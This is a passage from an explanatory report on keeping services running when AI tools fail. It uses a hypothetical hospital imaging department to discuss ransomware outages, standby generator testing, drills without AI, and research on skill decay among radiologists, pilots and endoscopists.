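The attackers released a decryption key after six days, but technicians took months to unlock, clean and check the systems. By September 21, 130 days after the attack, the HSE had restored 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. Those 130 days were nearly seven times as long as the withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026. Many systems returned much earlier, so most staff didn't spend the whole period working on paper. But a plan for manual work that covered only the first weekend would not have helped for most of the recovery.

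### What happens to patients

*Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, is one of several studies of how patients fare when hospitals lose their computers. It compares American hospitals hit by ransomware with hospitals that weren't, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The number of patients treated fell by about a fifth in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, the share who died there rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. The researchers estimate that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Studying people admitted before the attack makes the comparison more reliable, because hospitals under attack often send new patients elsewhere, which changes the mix of patients they treat.

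The patients sent elsewhere also affect other hospitals. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff et al., 2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego that kept their own systems while a neighbouring hospital group was under attack. It compared 19,857 visits over three consecutive four-week periods, the second starting when the attack began. During the attack, ambulance arrivals rose by 35%, the median time in the waiting room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without seeing a clinician rose from 158 to 360.

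*Ransomware Cyberattack Associated With Cardiac Arrest Incidence and Outcomes at Untargeted, Adjacent Hospitals* (2024) covers the same attack. Among people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, survival with good brain function fell from 40% before the attack to 4.5% during it, then rose to 41% afterwards. The study had only 78 cardiac arrests, including those inside the hospitals, so a few patients could change the percentages considerably.

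Shorter disruptions may do less harm. Ghafur and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared activity at English hospitals during the week-long attack in May 2017 with usual levels. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6%, but the researchers found no difference in deaths. Deaths are a crude measure of harm, though, and the effects of a delayed cancer diagnosis wouldn't show up in a week.

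None of these hospitals lost only an AI system. Ransomware can take away records, test results and phones together, so the death rates probably overstate what would happen if the imaging department had to read scans at half speed. The San Diego results are more relevant to planning, because a hospital that copes by sending patients to its neighbours needs to know whether those hospitals have room, particularly if they use the same AI and have lost it too.

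### Clearing the backlog

The imaging department's trouble also continues after its AI returns. With overtime and on-call staff, it postpones 200 routine scans a day, so 3,800 are waiting after a 19-day outage. The ten radiologists can then read only as many scans as arrive each day, so without extra work the backlog would never shrink. If they keep working the same overtime, the AI doubles its yield, from 100 scans a day to 200. Clearing the backlog therefore takes

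$$\frac{3{,}800}{200} = 19 \text{ days}.$$

If a service postpones $p$ cases a day for $T$ days and can later clear $s$ extra cases a day, recovery takes $Tp/s$ days. Here $p$ and $s$ happen to be equal, so the disruption lasts 38 days, twice as long as the outage. Half of the waiting happens after the AI is back. If a manager declared the emergency over on day 19 and sent the extra staff home, the backlog of 3,800 scans would remain.

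Recovery time is very sensitive to spare capacity:

| What the department does | Scans waiting after 19 days | Extra scans read per day once the AI returns | Days to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses overtime and on-call staff in the outage, then overtime alone | 3,800 | 200 | 19 |
| Does the same, but tired staff manage only half the later overtime | 3,800 | 100 | 38 |
| Keeps the four on-call radiologists as well as overtime afterwards | 3,800 | 600 | About 6 |
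| Has no reserve in the outage, then uses overtime | 9,500 | 200 | About 48 |

The four on-call radiologists make a large difference because the AI doubles their output too. If the hospital can afford them for only a limited number of extra days, it may do better to save some of those days for the recovery, as long as urgent scans still get read during the outage.

If an outage lasted 130 days, as the Irish recovery did, 26,000 scans would be waiting at the end, and clearing them through overtime would take another 130 days. Few departments could sustain that much overtime, so a plan for an outage this long has to include hiring or sending scans elsewhere.

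Working on paper adds another backlog. If the hospital's records system had also been down for the 19 days, the department would have 19 × 800 = 15,200 reports to enter. At two minutes each, that's about 500 hours of clerical work. Until that's done, a doctor who looks up a patient may not see the latest scan.

### A minimal restart kit

The imaging department could keep what it needs for a restart in one locked cabinet:

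| Item | Contents | Why the usual version may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Printed phone numbers for radiologists, technicians, suppliers, referring doctors and nearby hospitals | The list is in email or on the network |
| Communications | Radios or phones that don't use the hospital network or the public phone network, with power for at least 24 hours | Internet phones stop with the network, and mobile masts lose power |
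| Access | Sealed emergency passwords, door keys and an account that works without the central login system | The password program and the door locks need that system |
| Restart order | One page showing what each system needs, what to start first and who decides | The instructions are on an internal website |
| Software | A clean laptop, installation files, settings and an offline copy of the backups | The download site requires a login, or attackers have encrypted the backups |
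| Patient work | A daily copy of the scan list, blank report forms and the agreed order for postponing scans | The worklist is offline |
| AI check | The 400 old scans, their diagnoses and the error limit | The test runs on the supplier's own website |

The cabinet would contain patient data and passwords that give broad access, so the hospital should restrict who can open it and change any password after someone uses it. The hospital should also keep a second copy of the contents in another building. Each item needs a date and a named person to update it, since a two-year-old phone list is likely to include people who have left.

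## Testing whether standby capacity still works

Standby capacity can fail without anyone noticing because it isn't in daily use. A backup generator may have a dead starting battery, a phone list may be out of date, or an on-call radiologist's login may have expired, and only a test or an emergency will reveal the problem. The imaging department plans to get 300 extra readings a day from overtime and on-call staff, and the calculations so far include all 300 without allowing for any failures.

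### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose a standby unit develops hidden faults at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per year. Technicians test it every $T$ years and immediately repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the unit works. At a time $t$ later, the chance that it has failed is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ when that product is small. The chance climbs in a nearly straight line until the next test, so the average over the interval is about half the final value:

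$$\bar{U} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \left(1 - e^{-\lambda t}\right)dt \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

A generator that develops one hidden fault every ten years ($\lambda = 0.1$) and is tested yearly is out of order about 5% of the time. Quarterly tests reduce this to about 1.25%, even though faults occur just as often.

Very frequent tests can do more harm than good. If each test takes the unit out of service for a time $d$, it adds about $d/T$ to the unavailability, and the best interval is $\sqrt{2d/\lambda}$. For this generator and an eight-hour test, that is about seven weeks. Testing it for eight hours every week would leave it unavailable almost 5% of the time, about the same as testing it once a year. Tests also wear out parts, and a technician may leave a switch in the wrong position afterwards.

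The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, but an easy test won't. Suppose a short run without load catches 70% of a generator's faults, and the rest appear only under full load. With the easy test every quarter and a full test every three years, the average unavailability is

$$0.7 \times \frac{0.1 \times 0.25}{2} + 0.3 \times \frac{0.1 \times 3}{2} \approx 5.4\%.$$

That is slightly worse than one full test a year, despite many more tests. The generator would also have a long record of passes, which could make its owner overconfident.

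### What generator records show

Some of the best records of standby equipment come from emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants, which must be ready to start immediately even if no emergency occurs in decades (NEI Magazine). Yearly counts in *System Study*, an Idaho National Laboratory report (Ma, 2025), show that the generators at American reactors failed to start 85 times in 39,194 attempts from 2015 to 2024, or about once in 460.

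Most of the risk of failure comes after the generator starts. Generators failed another 88 times in 34,094 attempts to take on load and run for the first hour. After that, they failed 86 times in about 74,800 hours of running. At those rates, a generator has a 0.2% chance of failing to start, a 0.3% chance of failing in the first hour and a 2.6% chance of failing in the next 23 hours. A test that started the engine and promptly switched it off would cover only about 7% of the risk over those 24 hours. In 2024 the generators were also out of service for tests and maintenance about 1.4% of the time while their reactors were running.

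Hospitals generally use smaller commercial generators. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, estimated the reliability of this kind of equipment in the United States from maintenance records, tests and real outages. Their figures aren't specific to hospitals. They calculate the chance that a generator supplies power throughout an outage of length $t$ as

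$$S(t) = A\,(1 - F)\,e^{-t/M},$$

where $A$ is the share of time the generator is available, $F$ is the chance that it fails to start, and $M$ is its average running time before a failure. The last row of this table applies the same reasoning to a one-day outage.

| | Nuclear plants, 2015–2024 | Commercial, well maintained | Commercial, poorly maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures to start | 0.2% | 0.9–1.0% | Up to 2% |
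| Average running time before a failure | About 870 hours | About 1,100 hours | As little as 50 hours |
| Chance of failing to supply power for a full day | About 4.5% | About 3.6% | About 40% |

The nuclear and commercial figures use different definitions, so the small gap between them in the last row means little. Poor maintenance has a much larger effect than that gap. The risk of failure also grows with the length of the outage, and even a well-maintained commercial generator has about a 27% chance of failing at some point in a two-week outage.

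Marqusee and Stringer criticise planners who assume that generators always work, or who install one spare without considering how reliable each generator is. Nuclear plants have more than one generator partly because any of them can fail. Where one of two generators is enough, Ma estimates the chance of losing emergency power during a day at about 0.3%, including common-cause failures.

A hospital may not be able to tell from its own records how reliably its generator runs. If it runs the generator for half an hour a month, that is only six hours a year. At that rate, even a generator that fails once every 50 running hours would take about eight years, on average, to fail.

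Some faults in standby equipment appear only in a disaster. *The impact of Hurricane Maria on individuals living with non-communicable disease* quotes a mayor in Puerto Rico whose local hospital stayed open on the night of the storm, then closed for six days because its generator had failed. Another town's clinic had a working generator, but it was so old that staff ran it only part of the day for fear of breaking it. Both generators would probably have passed a short test.

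Tests can predict performance in emergencies if they are realistic enough. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) checked this for the nuclear generators, because more than 95% of the attempts to use them were tests. In real losses of power between 2003 and 2022, the generators had no failures in 597 starts, compared with 1.3 expected from the industry's usual rates. They failed once while taking on load (1.1 expected) and four times in 5,346 hours of longer running (6.3 expected). There were too few failures to show that the generators do better in emergencies, but the results give no sign that the tests were too easy.

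A fault found during an emergency usually can't be fixed in time. Operators could not quickly recover from about 14 of every 15 generator failures, and half of the unplanned repairs between 2013 and 2022 took longer than about 15 hours. The most common causes of failure were worn or faulty parts and human error. The human errors came mainly from maintenance and operating procedures, so maintenance itself caused some of the failures.

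### Tests of black-start plants

NERC's standard EOP-005-3, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*, requires tests of the plants that would restart the grid after a blackout. In the version that took effect in British Columbia in 2020, each plant must pass a test at least once every three calendar years. To pass, it must start without support from the grid and then energise a busbar. If energising one isn't possible, the tester may confirm that the plant could do it, for example by checking that the circuit breaker's closing relay works. The grid operator decides how long each test must last.

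If a plant develops one hidden fault every ten years, testing it every three years would leave it out of order about 14% of the time on average, with a 26% chance of being out of order just before a test. Plant owners have 24 hours to report any known change in what a plant can do, but they can't report faults nobody has found.

Grid operators must also verify every five years that the whole restart plan works, but they may do this by simulation. A simulation can test only what its designers include, so it may miss a problem such as an interrupted fuel supply.

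The staff who start the plants need only two hours of training every two years. Control-room operators get restoration training every year, and both groups' employers must take part in regional drills when asked.

Some black-start plants failed at the first attempt during the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. The European experts who investigated the blackout want such plants to be tested realistically every three years. According to Power Magazine, plants in these tests would run in different modes, supply particular kinds of demand, such as hydroelectric pumps or batteries, and keep an isolated part of the grid running. The experts also want grid companies and major users to hold joint exercises at least every three years to practise reconnecting customers and joining isolated parts of the grid. They call for the plant tests to be mandatory, but following their recommendations is voluntary.

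The three-year interval matches NERC's, so the main improvement would be in the faults each test can find. According to Global Transmission, FERC and NERC similarly recommended that Texas plants able to burn a second fuel carry out a complete start on that fuel alone. Companies there that did more than the required tests used the results to correct their restart plans.

### How a fallback shrinks

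A non-AI fallback can also fail unnoticed, often because something around it has changed, such as people leaving or the organisation taking on more work than the fallback was meant to handle.

| What changes | Effect on the imaging department | Inexpensive check |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four on-call radiologists moves away | It loses 50 scans a day | Phone all four every month, at varying hours |
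| The software for viewing scans without the AI loses support | It may be unable to open scans from a new scanner | Open a recent scan from every scanner each week |
| The records system adds a required field | Clerks can't enter reports written on the old paper forms | Fill in and enter one form each quarter |
| A repair contract lapses or excludes large outages | Nobody comes to fix the computers | Read the terms each year and call the emergency number |
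| The number of scans grows | More scans wait, although the fallback is no worse | Redo the capacity calculation every year |

Growth in demand is easy to miss because the AI can handle the extra work. Suppose the number of scans rises by 5% a year for three years, to 1,158 a day, and a faster AI lets the same ten radiologists read them all. Without the AI, the department can still read only 800 a day with overtime and on-call staff, so 358 scans must wait each day instead of 200.

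Emergency support contracts can also provide less help than expected. Marqusee and Stringer report that tests of backup power systems revealed limits in some contracts on when repair staff would come and for which kinds of failure. They also warn that repair times measured in normal conditions may be too optimistic for a long blackout, when parts and specialists are scarce. An AI supplier's support team could similarly be overloaded if all its customers called on the same day.

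Small risks add up when a fallback needs many things to work. Suppose it depends on ten items, such as logins, phone lists and contracts, and each develops a hidden fault once in ten years. If the hospital checks them all once a year, at least one will be faulty about 37% of the time. Quarterly checks reduce this to about 12%. Not every fault would stop the fallback, but some would, such as a login failure that prevents a radiologist from reading scans.

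Shelby argues that human oversight protects a service only if the staff are in place, can still do the work without AI, and practise it often enough. If a firm has let its manual process deteriorate, Shelby would classify the AI as having no alternative, whatever the firm's records show. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on reasoning and hypothetical examples. Measurements of manual fallbacks comparable to the generator records seem to be rare, so a hospital that assumes 50 scans a day per radiologist should treat that figure as a guess until it has tested the rate in practice.

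### Switching the AI off for a day

The checks in the table can find an expired login, but they can't show how many scans the department would read without its AI. To measure that, the department has to work a shift without the AI. Unlike most generator tests, this drill reduces service while it runs. If the department uses its overtime and on-call staff, 200 routine scans wait until the next day, when the department can clear them with the same overtime and the AI back on. Four such drills a year would delay about 800 scans out of 365,000.

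Staff should know that a drill will happen during the quarter, but not on which day. With several weeks' notice, managers would probably arrange full attendance and a light schedule, which they couldn't do before a real outage. The hospital should postpone the drill if a major accident sends it dozens of patients, but not if one radiologist is absent, since at least one would be away in about 40% of real failures.

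The first drill could involve two radiologists, and later drills the whole department. The safest method is to leave the AI running but hide its marks and draft reports from the people reading scans. A radiologist who is not on that day's rota can watch the AI's results and step in if a colleague appears to have missed something urgent.

But hiding the results won't reveal other programs that depend on the same supplier, such as dictation software. Once the safer drills have gone well, the hospital could find these programs by blocking all connections to the supplier, starting with two workstations. The observer would then have no AI results to check against, so a second radiologist should read the urgent scans from those workstations.

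Before the drill begins, the hospital should set the conditions for stopping it. It might restore the AI if any urgent scan waits more than an hour, if more than 20 urgent scans are waiting, or if the observer finds two serious misses. The person who decides whether to stop should not be reading scans or be responsible for the drill's success. Stopping early still gives a useful result, because the hospital learns at what point the fallback failed.

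During the drill, the department records how many scans each person reads, how long urgent and routine scans wait, and how soon the on-call radiologists start work. The results might look like this:

| Measure | Plan | Drill |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per radiologist in regular hours | 50 | 42 |
| On-call radiologists who come | 4 | 3 |
| Total read, including overtime | 800 | 630 |
| Routine scans left waiting | 200 | 370 |
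| Radiologists needed for the 300 urgent scans | 6 | 8 |

The last row matters most because the department had believed it could read every urgent scan with four of its ten radiologists absent, but at 42 scans each it could manage with only two absent. If individual totals typically varied by about 8 scans from the average, the average for ten people would vary by only about 2.5, so a drop from 50 to 42, even on a single day, would very likely be real rather than chance.

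Errors are harder to measure than speed. After the drill, a radiologist who didn't take part can review every scan on which the AI and the human reader disagreed. This misses mistakes that both made, so the department could also mix in 40 old scans with known diagnoses. If the usual error rate is 5%, the department would expect two errors in those 40 scans. Doubling the rate would raise that to four, a difference too small for one drill to detect reliably. Collecting 400 such readings would take about ten drills, or two and a half years at one drill a quarter.

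A one-day test also can't show whether people could keep up the pace for 19 days, just as a short generator run is weak evidence that the generator would last through a two-week blackout. The department could test endurance by having two radiologists work without the AI for two weeks while the other eight continue as usual. This would lose 100 readings a day, but five of the other radiologists could make up the difference by each working about an hour and a half of overtime with the AI, so no scans would have to wait.

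## Whether people keep skills they no longer use

In a drill without AI, the imaging department's radiologists might read 42 scans a day instead of the planned 50. One possible reason is skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of use. The psychologist Bainbridge explained why automation encourages skill decay in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using industrial plants and aircraft cockpits as examples.

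Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest of the job, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. Operators who only watch a machine get no practice at controlling the plant, so a once skilled operator may no longer be skilled. But when operators have to take over, something is usually wrong with the plant, and they need more skill than on an ordinary day. Clumsy corrections make the fault harder to diagnose, because the operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last correction.

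People also forget knowledge they rarely use, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of 1983 were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because their operators almost never step in. Operators at one plant seem to have sensed the problem. They switched the process to manual at night unless managers were there.

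Radiologists who work with AI are better placed than Bainbridge's operators because they still look at every scan and sign every report. But the AI marks the suspicious areas, so they get less practice at searching the rest of the image. Whether they keep the skill of reading scans unaided depends on how much they still use it.

### How fast unused skills fade

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 189 results from 53 articles on how well people perform a task they have learned after a period without practice. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports their findings in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. Performance had dropped by 0.01 after less than a day without practice and by 1.40 after a year or more. The larger drop would put an average performer below about 92% of people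 who had just finished training.

Performance declined more on mainly mental tasks than on mainly physical ones (1.15 against 0.75), and accuracy declined more than speed (1.02 against 0.33). But half the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only 2% from gaps of more than a year, so the figure for long gaps is based on little data. Wang's later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, pooled 35 studies closer to real workplace training. It found a smaller average drop, 0.38, and no clear linear link between the size of the drop and the length of the gap.

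The largest synthesis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve physical movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month and speed by about 0.06. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If reading scans followed the same pattern, a drill that only counted scans would miss much of the decline, because radiologists could still read close to 50 a day while overlooking more. People can also hurry and make more mistakes, or take more care and slow down, so the department has to measure both speed and accuracy.

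These rates are probably too high for the radiologists. They come from people who used a skill rarely or not at all after learning it, whereas a radiologist may have read scans unaided for 15 years and now reads 100 a day with AI. Another meta-analysis that Tatel cites suggests that practising a skill beyond competence protects it, although Arthur and colleagues found little sign of this in their own data. Reading a scan also depends much more on perception and judgement than on movement.

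People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it. Early in the twentieth century, a researcher named Swift taught himself to type over 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then practised again for 11 days. Another experimenter, Hill, tested his own typing after a gap of 25 years, and again 50 years after he had learned, when he was over 80. Both men had got worse, but relearning took them less time than learning had.

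### Airline pilots without their computers

Airline pilots resemble the radiologists more closely, because they keep working while computers do much of the flying. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator, removing the automation in stages. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, and all had trained thoroughly in flying without an autopilot or a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two still practised this even occasionally.

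The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. While descending towards the airport without either aid, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed 15% of the time, compared with 8% on full automation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Casner and colleagues judged these skills a little rusty but mostly intact.

The pilots had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Normally a computer follows the route and shows the aircraft's position on a map. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by VOR beacons, the ground stations that the FAA keeps as a fallback for GPS. All 16 had learned to do this, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune in a beacon and fly to it, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. But four didn't set the course for the final approach, seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing, three descended below the minimum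 altitude and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Airliners have another backup for GPS, but private pilots who always follow a GPS map could also lose the habit of keeping track of the flight, and then the beacons would help them less than one would expect from the FAA's coverage figures.

The researchers also introduced three instrument faults and disabled the alarms that would have reported them. The pilots nearly always remarked that something looked wrong, but they were worse at working out what it was. When one altimeter gave false readings, only 11 of the 16 compared it with the others, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 followed the readings until a stall warning went off, and eight set off the warning at least four times. Pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings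 in their airline's training did no better, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar faults.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This suggests that pilots can keep a skill by following along while the computer works, though inattentive pilots may have been weaker navigators to begin with. Nobody had tested these pilots before they flew automated aircraft, so the study can't show how much skill they had lost. The contrast between their two kinds of skill is better evidence, because the same pilots had learned both well and practised neither much.

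By analogy, a radiologist who looks directly at a tumour will probably still recognise it after years of working with AI. Searching the whole image in order, remembering which parts have been checked, and noticing that two findings don't fit together are more like navigation, and these skills are probably more likely to fade.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The most direct evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight possible growths on the live video. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

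Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the software arrived and, according to Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. At those rates, 60 fewer patients in every 1,000 would learn that they had an adenoma. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the real effect could be slight or very large.

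The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors tired or hurried. Zhou adds that the study didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

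The patients also changed, but one of the changes makes the result more convincing. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, and men are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The doctors may have missed mainly less dangerous growths, since the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, but there were too few of those to be sure.

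Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suspects that their habits changed instead. Another research group found that doctors' eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was on. In a published reply to the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov interpret this as doctors waiting for the software's cue instead of searching systematically. A doctor could pick up that habit within weeks and keep it on days without AI.

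In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, another of the replies, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) object to treating such changes as simple loss. They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a task, doctors sensibly give more attention to other parts, and that this becomes dangerous only if their institution doesn't preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is unavailable. This is a fair point about daily care. Zhou cites 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it, so a hospital could still find adenomas in more patients on most days even if unaided detection fell. But only the unaided detection rate matters for a fallback.

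Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question. They also suggested that trials may exaggerate AI's benefit if the participating doctors do worse without it than they used to.

### Norway and other contrary results

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

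| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After they lost access to it, they did about as well as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

The trial could still have missed a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%. AI hadn't improved their results, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors gained many months of ordinary practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

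Pedersen and colleagues think the difference between the Norwegian and Polish results may come from timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. On this view, using AI weakens the habit of searching, but the habit recovers after doctors stop. Mori co-authored both studies, which are the best evidence on each side.

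This explanation doesn't fit a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, whose doctors also used AI for only some examinations. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the researchers report that detection without AI did not decline, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept the improvement they had made while using AI. But three years of ordinary learning could hide a loss here too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it, though the comparison involved only six doctors.

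None of these studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for months and then tested them unaided, which would be the best way to test for skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. A temporary drop in some doctors' unaided detection seems plausible, but nobody has shown a lasting one.

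Three months is also too short to show much about what ten years would do. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Skills that people never learn

Someone may also lack a skill because AI did the work while they should have been learning it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, an unfamiliar library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

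The programmers who had AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. That is the skill people most need for checking an AI's output. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be chance. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

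How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and sorted the AI users into six groups. The three groups who asked for explanations or worked to understand the code had average quiz scores between 65% and 86%. The three who let the AI do most of the writing or correcting had averages between 24% and 39%. But each group had only a handful of people, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more regardless of how they used the AI.

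The quiz came straight after a single short session, so it doesn't measure what people learn over months at work. However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a much larger trial with a similar result. Among about a thousand high-school students, access to a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI.

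These results don't contradict the Norwegian trial. The programmers were learning something new, while the less experienced doctors in the trial had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so they already had a skill for the AI to support.

### What a slow first day means

If radiologists read only 42 scans on the first day without AI, they may have lost skill, they may never have had it, or they may just need time to adjust. The department can find out which by tracking how quickly they improve over the following days. Someone who is adjusting should speed up within a few days at most, since drivers in simulators needed only about half a minute to steer steadily again. Someone who has lost skill will probably take longer, but less time than a beginner would. A radiologist who never learned to read without AI will improve slowly and needs teaching.

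The two-week trial in which pairs of radiologists work without AI could therefore test whether practice restores their skill, as well as their endurance. If their daily totals climb from 42 to 50 by the fourth day, the department has a problem only with short outages. If the totals are still at 42 after two weeks, either practice alone isn't restoring the skill or the figure of 50 was always too high.

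Hospitals can't yet get these numbers from published research. In Poland, doctors' unaided detection fell by about a fifth within three months, though AI may not have been the cause. The general studies suggest that skills fade over months and years, and that judgement fades more than movement. The Norwegian results are consistent with either a quick recovery or no loss at all, and none of the colonoscopy studies measured how doctors improved day by day after AI was removed.

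### The imaging department at 40 scans a day

Suppose the unaided speed of every radiologist, including the four on call, falls by a fifth, from 50 scans a day to 40. The ten regular radiologists then read 400 scans instead of 500. In about an hour and a half of overtime, each reads 8 more scans instead of 10.

| | At 50 a day | At 40 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Ten radiologists in regular hours | 500 | 400 |
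| Their overtime | 100 | 80 |
| Four on-call radiologists | 200 | 160 |
| Total read | 800 | 640 |
| Routine scans postponed each day | 200 | 360 |
| Waiting after a 19-day outage | 3,800 | 6,840 |
| Days to clear them with AI and overtime | 19 | About 34 |
| Radiologists needed for the 300 urgent scans | 6 | 8 |

A fall of 20% in speed raises the number of postponed scans by 80%. If each radiologist reads $r$ scans in a normal day without AI, the number postponed is

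$$1{,}000 - (10r + 2r + 4r) = 1{,}000 - 16r,$$

where the three terms in brackets are regular hours, overtime and on-call work. Each scan that a radiologist can no longer fit into the day therefore adds 16 to the daily backlog.

In the grid's terms, the most severe single contingency has grown and the reserve has shrunk. Losing the AI now removes 600 readings instead of 500, and overtime and on-call staff now supply 240 instead of 300. The change would not show on an ordinary day, because the department still reads all 1,000 scans with AI.

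Skill decay can also be a common-cause failure, since relying on the same AI may slow everyone down at once. The hospital could reduce that risk by finding on-call radiologists who regularly read scans elsewhere without AI. If those four radiologists could still read 50 scans a day each, 320 scans would wait instead of 360.

With two AI systems from different suppliers, the department can still just cope if one fails. Five radiologists read 500 scans with the other system, five read 200 without AI, and the on-call radiologists read another 160. That leaves 140 scans for overtime. The five with AI can read 100 of them and the five without can read 40, which leaves no spare capacity. Before the decline, only the five without AI had to stay late.

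Regaining speed quickly would limit the backlog in a long outage. If each radiologist started at 40 scans a day and gained one a day until reaching 50, the decline in speed would add only 880 scans to the backlog, for a total of 4,680 after 19 days. In an outage lasting an afternoon, they would work at the lower speed throughout.

The department could also slow down without anybody losing skill. Suppose one radiologist retires each year, and each replacement trained entirely with AI and can read only 30 scans a day without it. After five years, half the department could read 50 scans a day without AI and half could read 30. After ten years, the whole department could read 300 scans a day in regular hours, just enough for the urgent ones if nobody was away. Refresher days wouldn't restore the old speed, because the new radiologists never had it.

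### Ways of keeping a skill in use

Mori told Scientific American that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now." Some evidence supports several remedies, but most of it comes from other kinds of work.

The most common proposal is to schedule work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to do this and to track performance with and without AI separately, and Levartovsky and Kopylov want the same for trainees. Bainbridge suggested in 1983 that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift. General research gives this some support, since occasional use may help slow decay. Aviation rules already rely on occasional use. Casner and colleagues note that pilots can go almost two years without flying and still be allowed to fly by sight without passengers, but only six months if they want to fly on instruments, which takes more mental work.

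The Polish study gives reason not to rely on unaided days alone. After the AI software was introduced, the doctors still did about 47% of their colonoscopies without it, far more practice than any hospital would schedule, yet their unaided detection fell. If AI caused the drop, this much unaided work didn't prevent it, possibly because the doctors couldn't see what they had missed. A radiologist who reads without AI should therefore get the AI's results, or preferably the known diagnosis, at the end of the session.

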